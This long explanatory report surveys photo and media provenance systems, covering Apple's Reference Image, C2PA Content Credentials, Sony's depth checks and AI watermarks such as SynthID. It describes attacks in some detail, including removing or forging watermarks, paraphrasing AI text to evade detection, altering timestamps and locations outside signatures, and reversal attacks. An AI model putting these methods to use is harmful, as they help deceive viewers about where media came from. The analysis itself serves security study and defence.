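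Apple says outsiders can check what its servers do. According to the Spanish translation of its paper, Faq-mac's *Entender la nueva "Imagen de referencia" de Apple* (2026), the company records each version of the server software in a public log that it can add to but not delete from. It publishes the compiled programs, and a phone sends data only to a server that can prove it is running a version in the log. Compiled programs are much harder to read than source code, so few people will be able to inspect them.

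It can be done to some extent. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, reverse-engineered the part of the system that runs on phones to evaluate its privacy, and sent it queries of their own. Their study came out in May, before Reference Image existed, so it doesn't test that feature.

Help Net Security's *Apple is building photo verification for the people who need it most* reports that the feature was also unavailable in China at launch because of regulatory requirements. In the European Union, owners of the new phones can't take reference photographs, although people there can still develop and view them. Journalists in either place would need another system.

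### Why Apple did not use C2PA

Apple gives two reasons for its separate design. First, C2PA-based systems attach a record after capture and then trust every later program in the chain, so one compromised program can corrupt the record without the viewer noticing. Second, the record can endanger photographers by linking a picture to a particular device or person.

The first reason is strong, because Nikon's camera signed too late and C2PA's validators have to rely on what each program recorded about earlier versions of a file. The second reason applies to a camera with one lasting certificate, but it applies less well to the Pixel 10, which uses a separate key for each picture. C2PA has also stopped using its core certificates to identify people.

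The two reasons better explain why Apple signs in the sensor than why it avoids the C2PA format. C2PA specifies what a manifest contains and how to check it, but it doesn't prevent a manufacturer from signing earlier. Apple could have developed the picture as it does now, signed it with a shared certificate and put the result in a manifest that other companies' validators could read. Instead, newsrooms that check Content Credentials can't automatically validate Apple's mark, as PhotoWorkout's *The iPhone Is Getting a ‘This Is Real’ Button in iOS 27* warned before the launch. A picture desk that receives photographs from a Sony, a Pixel and an iPhone will have to use two systems.

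The systems also handle editing differently. *Authenticated Camera Capture*, by Starling Lab, a research centre based at Stanford, notes that picture editors routinely crop photographs, correct exposure and add captions. These changes are legitimate, but each one alters the file's hash. C2PA uses a signed list of edits, which is only as reliable as the programs that write it. Apple's system lets people compare the edited picture with the original, which would expose even a change that no program recorded.

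The drawback is that the photographer has to show the original. Suppose she blurs a protester's face to protect him. The reference image still shows the face, so she can't use it to prove the rest of the picture is genuine without exposing him. With C2PA she can remove the camera's thumbnail, record the blur as an edit and publish the blurred version, but readers then have to trust her editing program. I don't expect either approach to replace the other while both problems remain.

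Other designers object to relying on one large company. IlSoftware.it describes Proof of Capture, a camera by María Benavente and Alex Hornstein that anyone can build for less than €100 from a Raspberry Pi, a small cheap computer, and a separate chip that holds the key. The design is public, so users don't have to rely on a manufacturer's account of how it works. But it uses an ordinary camera module, and the key chip signs what the computer passes to it. Someone who replaced the module with a device that played back stored pixels could probably obtain a genuine signature, an attack that Apple's sensor prevents.

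A start-up called CAIM1 also argues for openness. Engadget's *This prototype camera is fighting the good fight against AI photography* reports that the company's prototype uses a security chip whose internal design outsiders can audit, and that it expects to sell a camera in early 2027. Its founder has a commercial interest in criticizing closed systems. An auditable sensor with its own key would combine the strengths of both designs, but neither project offers one yet.

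### A photograph of a screen

Suppose someone generates a picture with AI, displays it on a good monitor and photographs the monitor with an iPhone in Reference mode. The sensor captures light from the monitor and signs the resulting data. Both keys are genuine, the timestamps are right, and Apple's servers develop the negative faithfully. The reference image is an accurate photograph of the monitor, but the scene on the monitor was generated by AI.

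InfoQ also collected the objection that a forger could photograph a fake image on a screen. Apple says its neural network tests whether the data could have come from one of its sensors, and in this case they did. A separate check might look for signs of a display, such as the rippled patterns that appear when the monitor's pixels don't line up with the camera's. Gregory notes that developers of specialist capture apps have looked for photographs of screens for some time, and that Apple doesn't specify in its paper whether its fraud analysis does so. If it does, the result will be a probability, which a forger may be able to lower with a sharper monitor or a fine print.

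Sony's Camera Verify service opens to individual photographers on 2 December 2026, according to *Vége az AI-val generált kamu képeknek?* on the Hungarian site hirek.prim.hu; previously only news organisations could use Sony's system. The camera records depth data when it takes the picture, and Sony uses the data to judge whether the subject was three-dimensional or a flat surface such as a print or a display.

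Depth measurement generally works by comparing two views. Light entering the left side of a lens gives a slightly different picture from light entering the right, and objects at different distances shift by different amounts between the two. A lamp post and the shopfront behind it therefore shift differently in a photograph of a street, but in a photograph of a monitor showing the same street, all the shifts fit a single plane, however convincing the perspective looks.

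The photographer receives the result as a web report, and she can send the link to a client or add it to a social media post. The report shows that a compatible Sony camera took the picture, summarises the edits and lists the person or organisation that issued the report. Some entries are compulsory, but she can leave out the rest. A link is easy to copy, so a reader should still check that the report is for the picture in the post and not for an unaltered original.

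A flat result does not prove deception. A genuine photograph may show a flat subject, such as a mural, a page of a contract or a painting. Distant hills may also look flat, because beyond a certain range the shifts are too small to measure. The test therefore works best on close, cluttered scenes, and someone has to decide whether a flat result makes sense for the subject.

A three-dimensional result rules out the simplest form of the trick, a single picture on a flat screen. It might not rule out a forgery made by cutting up prints and standing the pieces at different distances, or by projecting an image onto a shaped surface. Both methods would take more work than pointing a camera at a monitor and would be hard to do convincingly at scale. Sony claims only that the technology helps to rule out rephotographed displays, and states that the service does not guarantee that what a photograph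 shows is factual.

A depth sensor cannot detect a staged scene, because two actors in borrowed uniforms are as three-dimensional as two soldiers. A camera that signs their photograph has recorded them correctly. The time window may help, for example if the supposed event happened a week earlier, and so may the location, if the photographer chose to include it. Otherwise the evidence has to come from outside the file, from other people's photographs of the same moment, witnesses, or someone who recognises the actors.

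## What happens when the credential is removed from the file?

A camera's signed record, called a manifest, helps a reader only if it arrives with the picture, and often it doesn't. The manifest is stored in a part of the file that people never see. Anyone can delete it without a key or special skill, and many people do so without knowing it was there.

### Why records disappear

The simplest way to lose the credential is to take a screenshot, which copies the pixels on the screen into a new file with no link to the original. Converting a picture to another format can also remove it, because a program that doesn't support C2PA may keep only the pixels. In its July guidance, C2PA tells organisations not to take screenshots of their AI-generated pictures or re-export them through tools that remove metadata. Organisations can follow this advice until they publish a picture, but they can't control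 what other people do with it afterwards.

Most websites compress uploaded pictures to save bandwidth, which can break the record in two ways. If the site drops the manifest in the process, the record is gone. If it keeps the old manifest, the hard binding fails and a validator reports a mismatch, which may alarm a reader more than a missing record would. To pass on a working credential, the site has to sign a new manifest that records the compression, which requires a certificate and some engineering work.

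Some services remove metadata to protect privacy, which also deletes the manifest. NIST counts this among the benign reasons for removing metadata, but people also remove it to deceive. A file whose manifest was removed to deceive looks the same as one that lost it by accident.

Organisations that want to keep their provenance records can lose them too. C2PA describes a company that runs a freelancer's signed picture through older production software, which strips the manifest before the picture reaches the final-stage tools that could have read it. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Digital watermarking for interoperable and durable Content Credentials*, stripping remains common as images circulate, even though platforms such as LinkedIn and TikTok have adopted the standard.

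### Finding a stored copy

C2PA's remedy is to keep another copy of the manifest outside the file and link the picture to it with a soft binding, meaning a watermark or fingerprint, that still works after the credential is removed. C2PA calls the combination of signed metadata, watermark and fingerprint Durable Content Credentials.

Suppose the publisher of the ceremony photograph wants its record to survive a social network that strips metadata. With a watermark, the process would go as follows:

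1. The publisher's system embeds an invisible watermark that carries an identifier, a number standing for this picture. It does this before signing, because the watermark changes the pixels that the hard binding covers.
2. The system writes the identifier and the name of the watermarking method into the manifest as a soft binding assertion, then signs the manifest.
3. It sends a copy of the manifest to a manifest repository, a database that other people's software can query.
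4. The social network strips the manifest. A reader's browser finds none, looks for watermarks that it can read and recovers the identifier.
5. The browser sends the identifier and the method's name to the repository, which returns any manifests that match.
6. The browser checks the recovered manifest's signature and certificate and shows the record beside the picture.

A fingerprint can also be used to find the missing manifest, without changing the picture. The publisher computes the fingerprint and stores it with the manifest, and the reader's software computes it again from the copy. C2PA's interface also lets the software upload the whole picture for the repository to match, which is convenient for an ordinary news photograph but risky for someone checking an unpublished leak.

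The recovered record describes the publisher's original, not the copy on the reader's screen. The hard binding can't match the copy because the network has compressed it. The signature still protects the record, but the connection between the record and this copy depends on the watermark or fingerprint, which is designed to tolerate changes. If AFP's photograph of the ceremony had carried a watermark that survived the editing, a lookup of the Truth Social picture would have returned AFP's record. A reader could then have compared the picture with the record's thumbnail, which would have shown both gloves, but a reader who saw only AFP's name might have concluded that AFP had published the altered version.

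As a partial safeguard, C2PA suggests that the signer store a fingerprint of the picture in the manifest, and that the reader's software compare it with the fingerprint of the copy. This helps when someone has transferred a watermark from one picture to a quite different one. It is less likely to catch a small edit, such as removing a glove, because the fingerprint may change very little.

NSA and its partners mention experiments in which people used Durable Content Credentials to recover records from printed copies, which is impossible with embedded metadata alone.

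### Who keeps the copies

C2PA expects news organisations and the makers of watermarks and editing tools to run repositories, and some companies to keep one for their own use. A repository can't alter a manifest undetected, because the signature would no longer verify. But it can lose the manifest, withhold it or shut down, and a photograph may well outlast the company that stores its manifest.

A repository can also return a genuine manifest that contains false information. In one of C2PA's examples, a forger strips the metadata from a journalist's audio recording, makes her watermark unreadable and adds a new watermark. The forger then registers a manifest with a watermark company, and a lookup works as intended and returns that manifest. C2PA says the listener will notice that the forger, not the journalist, signed it. But a listener who has never heard of the journalist has no reason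 to expect her name, so protecting that listener depends on whom the repository allows to register manifests and what it checks.

Privacy also becomes harder to protect. Watermarks are meant to persist, and NIST points out that people can't see a covert one. A photographer who removes a picture's metadata before posting it may still be publishing a watermark with a number that leads to her stored record. In an earlier edition of its guidance, C2PA recommended that repositories let creators redact or remove their records. This protects the photographer if the repository's operator complies, but the number stays in every copy of the picture.

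Software must also find the right repository. Adobe and Digimarc, which use different watermarks, demonstrated one solution, in which each picture carries two watermarks. One holds the identifier. The other, Adobe's open-source TrustMark, holds only a number for the first watermark's type. The browser reads that number, loads the right decoder and fetches the record from whichever company has it. This let each company's browser extension read the other's pictures.

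The signpost's number comes from a list of approved methods that C2PA maintains. By autumn 2026 the list had 57 entries, 48 of them watermarks and nine fingerprints. Only six providers gave a public address for lookups, and one of those was a demonstration service that signed with test certificates. Adobe's and Digimarc's entries gave no address, so a developer would have to get it from the companies. Google's SynthID, the most prominent AI watermark, was not on the list, so software that follows the list can't use it to recover a manifest. The list doesn't rank its methods by quality. One entry uses SHA-256, a cryptographic hash, as a fingerprint, so it can't match a picture that a website has compressed.

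C2PA has specified a more open alternative, which stores the watermark's value and the address of the repository holding the record on a distributed ledger, the kind of shared database that underlies cryptocurrencies. No single company would control the index, but ledger entries are usually permanent, which is a problem for creators who want to withdraw a record. Young and colleagues say that researchers still need to establish best practice, including whether a central collection of repositories would work better than a decentralised one.

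### False matches with fingerprints

Software that looks up a fingerprint needs a limit on how many digits can differ in a match. A low limit will make it miss genuine copies that someone has cropped or captioned, and a high limit will make it match unrelated pictures.

In an idealised fingerprint of 64 binary digits, each digit of an unrelated picture is an independent coin toss. There are 2⁶⁴ possible fingerprints, or about 18.4 billion billion. If the software accepts up to five differing digits, it accepts the exact fingerprint, the 64 that differ in one digit, the 2,016 that differ in two, and so on, for a total of 8,303,633. An unrelated picture therefore has about a 4.5 in 10 trillion chance of matching. In a database of one billion images, each lookup would return about 0.00045 false matches on average.

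| Differing digits accepted | Acceptable fingerprints | False matches per lookup | False matches per million lookups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 | 8.3 million | 0.00045 | 450 |
| Up to 8 | 5.1 billion | 0.28 | 280,000 |
| Up to 10 | 184 billion | 10 | 10 million |

Raising the tolerance from five to ten multiplies the false matches by about 22,000. C2PA's interface returns at most ten results unless the software requests more, so at the higher tolerance false matches alone could fill the list.

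Real fingerprints produce more false matches because their digits are not independent. In the simple method that compares each square of a small grid with the average brightness, neighbouring squares tend to give the same digit, and outdoor photographs tend to have bright sky at the top. In an extreme case, if the 64 digits came in 32 pairs of identical digits, a tolerance of five digits would allow up to two pairs to differ and produce about 123 false matches per lookup. A tolerance of ten would produce about 57,000.

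Longer fingerprints reduce accidental matches. One text fingerprint on C2PA's list has 256 digits and allows up to 32 of them to differ in a match. If the digits were truly random, a false match would almost never occur. But a longer fingerprint doesn't help to tell apart pictures that really are similar. Two photographers side by side on 23 September would have taken nearly the same picture of the handshake, and a good fingerprint should give nearly the same number for both.

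Young and colleagues conclude that fingerprinting cannot support what they call high-confidence validation, although it remains useful for investigators who check matches by hand. Manual checking also takes more resources than the lookup, because the repository has to store thumbnails for people to compare, and video may need a fingerprint for every frame.

### Hiding an identifier in the picture

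A watermark avoids near matches by carrying an exact number. It doesn't have enough room for the manifest. A 10,000-byte manifest is 80,000 bits, whereas most payloads described on C2PA's list are between 32 and 256 bits.

One company on the list derives its 32-bit identifier from a hash. Although 32 bits allow about 4.3 billion identifiers, there is an even chance that two pictures share one after about 77,000 registrations if the hashes behave like random numbers. A company that issues numbers in order doesn't have this problem.

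Reading errors matter more when a watermark has to point to a record than when it only has to be detected. If a decoder reads each bit of a 32-bit watermark correctly 95% of the time, the result is overwhelming evidence that a watermark is present, but the chance of getting all 32 bits right is only 19%, and one wrong bit may lead to the wrong record or to none. Designers therefore repeat the information or add error-correcting codes. According to NIST, more redundancy leaves less room for data, and making more room means changing the picture more.

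*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes SynthID, the watermarking system that Google DeepMind built for pictures and video frames. An encoder adds the mark, and a decoder reads it without seeing the original picture. The developers treat detecting the mark and reading its payload as separate problems, so the decoder might still detect that a Google tool made a damaged picture after the payload has become unreadable. Because the encoder works on finished pictures, Google can use it with any image generator, but it has to avoid visibly damaging them.

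By October 2025 Google had added its SynthID watermark to more than ten billion images and video frames. Gowal and colleagues expect the software that detects watermarks to run far more often than the software that adds them, since social networks and search engines may check most of what people share. They compared rival methods with a version of SynthID available to partners, setting each to flag 0.1% of unmarked images by mistake.

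Google reports that its version had the best quality and the best resistance to common changes, but it ran the comparison itself. It also says that perfect security is impossible and that it aimed to make the main attacks difficult and expensive.

Google also uses the name SynthID for text watermarking, but NIST says that version resembles other text schemes, which work differently. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word, or part of a word, from a set of likely candidates. In one common scheme, a secret key and the preceding words determine which half of the vocabulary counts as "green" at each step, and the software nudges the model towards green words. Someone with the key can then check for the watermark by counting the green words.

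### What happened to watermarks in tests

In 2024 NIST found that watermarks spread throughout the content usually remained clear after common edits such as compression, with only a slight loss of confidence. Whether a watermark survives cropping depends on the scheme. *WaTeRFlow* (2025) includes a test with a crop that kept 70% of a picture's height and width, or about half its area, and its results suggest that existing methods tend to concentrate their watermarks either in the centre or around the edges.

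NIST's survey of deliberate attacks is a useful baseline, although its figures are now old.

| Content | Removal | Forgery |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Attackers could train an AI system to strip marks without knowing the scheme | Reduced detectors' performance by about 5–20%, depending on the method |
| Text | Repeated paraphrasing cut detection to 20% for passages of about 225 words | For some schemes, detectors attributed 80% of an attacker's texts to another model |
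| Audio | Marks resisted the distortions in their training but not deliberate attacks | Marks resisted several kinds of forgery, less well if the attacker had the watermarking model |
| Video | Little research | Little research |

Detecting a watermark in text depends heavily on the text's length. If 70% of the words in a marked text are green, compared with 50% in ordinary writing, a 200-word passage would contain about 140 green words, where chance would give 100. The chance count typically varies by about 7 in either direction, so 140 is strong evidence. If another model rewrites half the words, the count drops to about 120. That excess of 20 is less than three times the typical variation, and a cautious detector might require four times.

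If half the words in an 800-word passage were rewritten, about 480 words would count as green, compared with 400 expected by chance. The typical variation is 14, so the watermark would still be clear. This estimate is simplified, because changing one word also changes which later words count as green, but it agrees with NIST's finding that paraphrasing had little effect on detection in passages longer than about 400 words.

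Young and colleagues still regarded text watermarks as too weak for many purposes in January 2026. One company has since added a text watermark to C2PA's list and says the watermark survives paraphrase and translation. That would be an advance on the schemes that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes described in 2025, but the entry contains no test results.

The 2025 survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* describes several ways to remove a watermark from an image. In regeneration attacks, another AI model redraws the image. Adversarial attacks make small changes to the image that cause detection errors. Other attacks estimate the hidden pattern from a large collection of marked images, which works when a scheme adds the same pattern to all of them.

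Until recently, a common argument was that removing a watermark ruins the picture, based mostly on evidence from regeneration. *WaTeRFlow* reports that strong regeneration can suppress a watermark but severely degrades the image. *MetaSeal* (2025) reports that regeneration made its own mark unreadable and lowered the picture's score on a standard measure of similarity to the unmarked original from 35.58 to 23.23 decibels. On a brightness scale of 0 to 255, the typical error rose from about 4 steps to about 18. That is a considerable error, although a viewer without the original for comparison might not notice it.

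Newer attacks can also remove watermarks, making them less reliable for recovering a credential. Young and colleagues cite studies that removed watermarks from images and audio almost perfectly, with minimal loss of quality. *MarkNull* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that requires no knowledge of the watermarking scheme and no access to its detector. Across nine image schemes, it reduced the average share of hidden bits that the decoder reads correctly to 53%. Guessing would give 50%, so an identifier stored in the watermark would be unrecoverable. The paper reports no perceptible damage to the images, and a faster version of the attack took half a second per image.

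They also report complete success against SynthID-Image. That result comes from the attack's developers, and the favourable comparison of SynthID with its rivals comes from Google, so an independent test would be stronger evidence than either.

The most encouraging result for defenders comes from *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026). Its watermark survived regeneration at the attack's default strength and at settings just below and above it. Another attack, designed for this family of watermarks, did no better than random noise. This doesn't contradict Cao and colleagues, since a mark can resist one attack and fail against another. The scheme puts its mark into the random noise an image generator starts from, so it could be used by an AI company but not by a photographer.

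AI editing can also weaken a watermark when the user has no wish to remove it. *When Denoising Becomes Unsigning* (2026) reviews studies in which editing with diffusion models, which produce pictures by gradually removing noise, severely weakened watermarks. Some researchers have responded by training watermarks against simulated edits or building them into the generation process. If phones keep adding AI editing features, a test that covers only compression and cropping will overstate how many watermarks survive everyday use.

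There is less evidence for audio and video than for images. The near-perfect removal of audio watermarks that Young and colleagues cite was for speech. Cao and colleagues tried their attack on two video watermarking schemes and cut bit accuracy to about 50% in both. Two schemes are too few to judge video watermarks in general, but attacks on images evidently can carry over to video.

### Forging a mark

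If the watermark is removed, a reader cannot recover the manifest. A forged watermark can lead the reader to somebody else's manifest, which could attribute the picture to a news agency that did not take it.

NIST also describes a simpler trick for text, in which someone makes a small but important change to a watermarked passage, such as inserting abusive language, and the passage still appears to come entirely from the AI model. Making the watermark harder to remove only makes this trick more effective.

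One defence is to tie the mark to what the picture shows. *MetaSeal* hides a cryptographic signature that depends on the content, so the mark should not be valid if someone copies it into another picture. But the signature is useful only while the decoder can read it, and regenerating the picture defeated the scheme. C2PA's fingerprint comparison has the same aim and takes fewer resources, but it can only tell pictures apart as well as the fingerprint does.

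Public access to a detector makes both removal and forgery easier, because an attacker can keep changing a file until the detector gives the desired result. Young and colleagues recommend that companies use multiple watermarks or unique keys before opening a detector to the public, and Gowal and colleagues mention limiting the number of queries. Durable Content Credentials, however, work best when every browser can read the marks. Anyone can read Adobe and Digimarc's signpost, including people who want to remove it.

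### Can any watermark be safe from removal?

Researchers have proved that some kinds of watermark can always be removed. One proof covers invisible watermarks that leave a picture's pixels close to those of an unmarked version. Adding a moderate amount of random noise to both versions makes them practically indistinguishable to any detector. A generative model can then restore a natural-looking picture.

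The proof applies only when the watermarked picture closely resembles an unmarked version. It doesn't cover schemes that let the watermark influence the whole composition, because their pictures have no unmarked version to resemble. These schemes can still be vulnerable to attack. One of them builds a ring pattern into the starting noise, and NIST reports that attackers removed this watermark when they had either enough access to the detector or a large collection of marked images.

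Other proofs, which concern text, reach the stronger conclusion that an attacker can in principle defeat any watermark. NIST notes that these proofs differ in their assumptions about the attacker's computing power and ability to change a text without spoiling it, what counts as successful removal, and how far the user can constrain the model's output. An attacker can plausibly change a school essay without spoiling it, since a free model can paraphrase it adequately. This is less plausible for a long technical document, where each rewording may introduce an error.

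Mathematically, even after paraphrasing has removed nearly all signs of AI, a detector's ability to classify text from one source improves exponentially with the number of independent samples. A platform that suspects an account of posting AI-written reviews could examine hundreds of them together, but this wouldn't help a reader who has only one review.

How much the proofs matter depends on who wants to remove the mark. Young and colleagues expect advanced attackers, such as those working for governments, to defeat signed metadata, watermarks and fingerprints. Some people also have a motive to remove the marks that AI companies put on synthetic pictures, and doing so appears to be getting easier.

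A news agency that wants its record to survive posting on a social network is in a better position, because the network compresses the photograph to save money and isn't trying to remove the watermark. The proofs about determined attackers therefore don't apply. Someone who wants to discredit the photograph could still remove the watermark from their own copy, but other copies would keep theirs, and the agency would still have the original.

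## How can a valid credential still mislead?

A Content Credential can reach a reader intact, pass every check and still mislead her. Google (2025) describes the Pixel 10's credentials as a first step towards dividing digital content into media that comes with verifiable proof of how it was made and media that doesn't. Media in the first group can still mislead, because a signature verifies whether the signer was honest, careless or lying. It also verifies when the detail that matters is in a part of the file that the signature doesn't cover. Depending on the failure, the specification, the validators or the signer's practices may need to change.

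### False and incomplete statements

The simplest failure is a signed statement that was never true, which can happen even when the signer is honest. Nikon's Z6III produced one when it signed an imported file as a new exposure. Young and colleagues point out that the owner of an ordinary PC can modify any program on it, including one that writes manifests. Hardware can stop the owner from copying the signing key but does little to stop a modified program from using it. A software company's certificate may therefore end up on a statement that the company never intended to make. Phones are safer because Android and iOS can detect whether someone has removed the system's restrictions. Signing in a data centre is safer still because the company's own staff control the machines.

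The main remedy is for signers to protect their software well and for certificates to show accurately how well they do so, which C2PA's assurance levels address. But when Young and colleagues wrote in January 2026, there was no guidance on how to show these levels to viewers, so a photograph signed on a poorly protected laptop could look the same as one signed on a secure server.

A signer can also mislead by leaving something out. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) generated 500 pictures with Stable Diffusion XL, an open image generator, and added an invisible watermark from Meta to each. They then signed every picture twice with the same key. One manifest named the generator and gave the source type for AI-made content. The other recorded an edit by a program called PhotoEditor and gave no source type. Both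 manifests were cryptographically valid. The public checking site Verify labeled the first version as AI-generated and the second as an edited picture, with no mention of AI.

The misleading manifest contained no claim that a camera had taken the picture. Its history began with an edit, so a reader would have had to assume that someone had photographed the scene. The site also warned that it didn't recognise the issuer, because the researchers had made their own certificate. They argue that the warning would disappear if someone opened an AI picture in a trusted program such as Photoshop, edited it lightly and exported it with a credential. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. The experiment shows that the format allows a manifest to leave out how a picture was made, but not how often trusted programs produce such manifests.

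Nemecek and colleagues suggest that C2PA require signing programs to look for existing watermarks before they issue a manifest. This would catch mistakes by honest users who didn't know where a picture came from. But every editing program would need to be able to read every company's watermark. That is a long way off while Google's SynthID is missing from C2PA's list of approved methods.

Some records are accurate but too vague to help. Slides by the software developer Tim Bray (2025) reproduce the manifest of a photograph edited in Adobe's Lightroom. The manifest records the new exposure and sharpness as exact numbers, but it records a crop only as "Rotated Crop", which doesn't show who or what was removed. The slides also cover a Pixel 10 photograph edited with Magic Eraser, Google's tool for removing objects. Its source type shows that generative AI changed part of the picture, but the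 same value would apply whether the owner had erased a litter bin or a witness. Signing programs can fix this by recording the affected region and keeping a thumbnail of the earlier version, both of which C2PA already allows.

### Genuine pictures with false captions

A credential describes a file, but not the caption someone posts with it on social media. Someone can post a signed, unaltered photograph of last year's flood and say the flood happened this morning, and the credential will still pass every check. Young and colleagues consider cases where someone presents an old catastrophe as new to cause alarm, or dismisses a current event as an old one.

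This kind of fraud is older than AI and doesn't require it. For example, a claimant can send an insurer a genuine photograph of somebody else's dented car. In his 2024 slides, *Authenticity from the attacker's perspective*, Neal Krawetz lists insurance, banking and shipping among the industries that deal with such fraud, alongside news and propaganda.

The specification can't prevent someone from putting a misleading caption on a picture with a valid credential, and the signer has usually lost control of the picture by then. A validator can help by prominently showing the date and place of capture, so that readers can compare them with the caption. This works only if the date and place are reliable.

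### Dates and places outside the signature

Krawetz, who writes the Hacker Factor blog on image forensics, later studied C2PA's security with researchers at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and an NSA employee. Their paper, *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), examines version 2.2 of the specification, a selection of validators and an early version of the Conformance Program. It also presents what they describe as the first formal-methods analysis of C2PA's core protocols.

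In formal analysis, researchers describe signing and checking mathematically as an exchange of messages between parties, and a program works out which sequences of events are consistent with what one party has seen. The researchers found that a validator can accept a file even if the program that signed it did not have the same timestamp as the validator.

A valid credential can show an altered date. The timestamp refers to the claim's signature, but nothing the signer signed refers to the timestamp, so someone can replace the original timestamp and the file will still pass validation. Golaszewski and colleagues did this to a test picture, and Verify displayed the altered date without noting that it might not be the original.

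An honest authority stamps the current time, so a replacement timestamp can make a picture look newer than it is but not older. The newer date could still support a false caption on the photograph of last year's flood. It could also harm a genuine picture, since the date might fall after the signer's certificate had expired or been revoked. The researchers propose that signers include timestamped evidence among the assertions they sign, which would require changes to the specification and to signing programs. Apple's Reference Image already puts an earlier timestamp inside the signed data.

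Location data has a similar weakness on some phones. C2PA lets programs exclude parts of a file other than the manifest from the hard binding, and the Pixel 10 Pro stores the GPS position in an excluded part. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the position in a photograph from the phone, and ProofMode Verify, a validator that had passed the Conformance Program, displayed the false location without reporting a problem.

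C2PA permits such exclusions for privacy, so that people can delete a location later without breaking the signature. But a false location can do harm, and C2PA expects signing programs to exclude only harmless bytes. Google could put the location in a signed assertion, which C2PA already lets later programs remove. Golaszewski and colleagues would prefer the specification to protect the whole file and handle deletions with additional signatures. The quickest remedy is for validators to stop showing unsigned details beside signed ones.

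### Validators that disagree

Two validators can examine the same file and reach opposite results. *C2PA and Untrusted Certificates*, a post on Krawetz's blog, reports months of work on tools that checked C2PA's certificates differently and got different answers. Golaszewski and colleagues describe an AI-generated picture signed by the faulty Nikon Z6III. After Nikon revoked the camera's certificate, Adobe's Inspect tool still reported the signature as valid, while another validator, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid. Neither tool mentioned the revocation.

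The researchers blame missing information in manifests, such as which version of the specification a program followed, and rules that leave validators too much freedom. Version 2.3 addresses part of the first problem by letting programs record the version and trust list they used. The second problem remains. If revocation checks are optional, two validators can both follow the specification and still disagree about a stolen key.

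A file can also pass validation and later fail it without being changed. One picture that Arizona's Secretary of State signed in a pilot project passed in January 2025 but failed a year later in both Verify and Adobe's tool. Golaszewski and colleagues attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months, so a credential that lasts a year is of limited use to an election office. If expiry was the only cause, a trusted timestamp would have kept the signature valid, but adding one is up to the signer.

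C2PA says that its Conformance Program "guarantees interoperability across products". According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*, the programme establishes that a product creates, signs and reads manifests correctly. Golaszewski and colleagues found that version 0.1 of the programme set no security requirements for validators and relied largely on what companies reported about their own products, without examining how the products worked. Later versions may be stricter. Requiring every validator to reproduce agreed results on a shared set of test files before C2PA lists it would settle many disagreements between validators with little effort.

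### How much of the criticism holds?

Krawetz's main complaint in the post on certificates is that C2PA relies on "unverified contents with unverified certificates". The post includes a picture that someone else forged by exploiting several weaknesses in the certificates, any one of which would have been enough. He concludes that C2PA makes it trivially easy to impersonate people and falsely attribute pictures to them. His criticism also reached NIST, which linked in AI 100-4 to a comparison of C2PA with SEAL. Krawetz created SEAL as a rival format, so he has an interest in C2PA's failure as well as a detailed knowledge of its faults.

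Krawetz and C2PA agree that a valid signature doesn't make the contents of a credential true. Krawetz considers this a defect that makes the system dangerous, while C2PA considers it the reason to show readers who signed. Both positions are reasonable, and which is more persuasive depends on whether readers treat a credential as a signer's statement or as proof.

The coalition addresses unverified certificates with its official trust list, which defeats the simplest impersonation, a home-made certificate in a news agency's name. Young and colleagues concede that a forger could still obtain a genuine certificate with a misleading name if the authority's checks failed to catch it. They regard the measures that came with version 2.3, including enforced security levels for certificates, as a mitigation. Golaszewski and colleagues say that version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of their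 suggestions, but that version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns.

They also conclude, more broadly, that C2PA achieves none of five security goals. Two are C2PA's own claims, that validators can detect changes to a manifest and to the parts of the file that the hash covers. The researchers' other three goals are that signer and validator agree on the time, that validators agree with each other, and that the hash covers the whole file. Their argument that C2PA misses all five depends on revocation checks being optional. If a thief has a signing key and the validator doesn't check whether it has been revoked, nothing else in the design prevents the thief from signing files that pass validation. No signature system can protect against a stolen key until someone reports the theft, so the fault specific to C2PA is that it lets validators ignore the report.

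C2PA made the revocation check optional to protect readers' privacy. Golaszewski and colleagues point to an established alternative, in which the authority publishes a list of every certificate it has revoked. A validator downloads the whole list and searches it locally, so the authority never learns which certificate the reader is checking. C2PA's specification forbids these lists. Unless the coalition has a reason for the ban that the researchers missed, this is one of the easier faults to fix.

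Two other reviews identify related problems, although both are based on documents rather than product tests. The Shostack + Friends Blog found that C2PA's own threat analysis assumes attackers have no access to private keys, but also lists forgery with a stolen key as a threat. The review recommends a separate list of threats and required controls that developers could follow. *Combating the Effects of Cyber-Psychosis* (2025) compares C2PA with older systems for protecting individual objects, such as signed email and signed software. It concludes that C2PA partly establishes where a file came from, but has no rules for protecting the file over its lifetime and no explicit relationship between a file and the keys that protect it. The expired picture from Arizona shows the practical effect of that gap.

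Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. Their paper is a preprint, and Krawetz is one of its leading contributors, but anyone with the files and the validators can repeat the tests of dates, locations and conflicting results. The advice is strongest where a court or an automated system would accept a credential without other evidence. A picture editor who treats the credential as one clue among several takes less risk.

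### Making a real photograph look artificial

An accurate credential can also discredit a genuine photograph. Young and colleagues describe an attack in which someone uses a generative tool to make a trivial change to a genuine photograph. The tool correctly signs a manifest recording that AI altered part of the picture. A website then reduces this record to a label such as "AI-modified", which gives people who want to dismiss the photograph an official-looking reason to do so. The researchers call this a reversal attack because it inverts what viewers conclude from the signals.

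A similar trick works with detectors. Someone feeds a real photograph into a generator, gets a close synthetic copy and publishes a detector's correct finding that the copy is synthetic. Viewers who can't tell the two images apart may conclude that the original is fake.

Young and colleagues analyzed the manifest attack in theory and did not measure how viewers respond to it. They cite evidence that people already use the results of AI checks to dismiss authentic content, including Mahsa Alimardani's January 2026 essay in The Atlantic about how suspicion of AI is used as a political weapon in Iran. Many phones also retouch photographs with AI without telling the owner, so an honest photographer's work could get the same label by accident.

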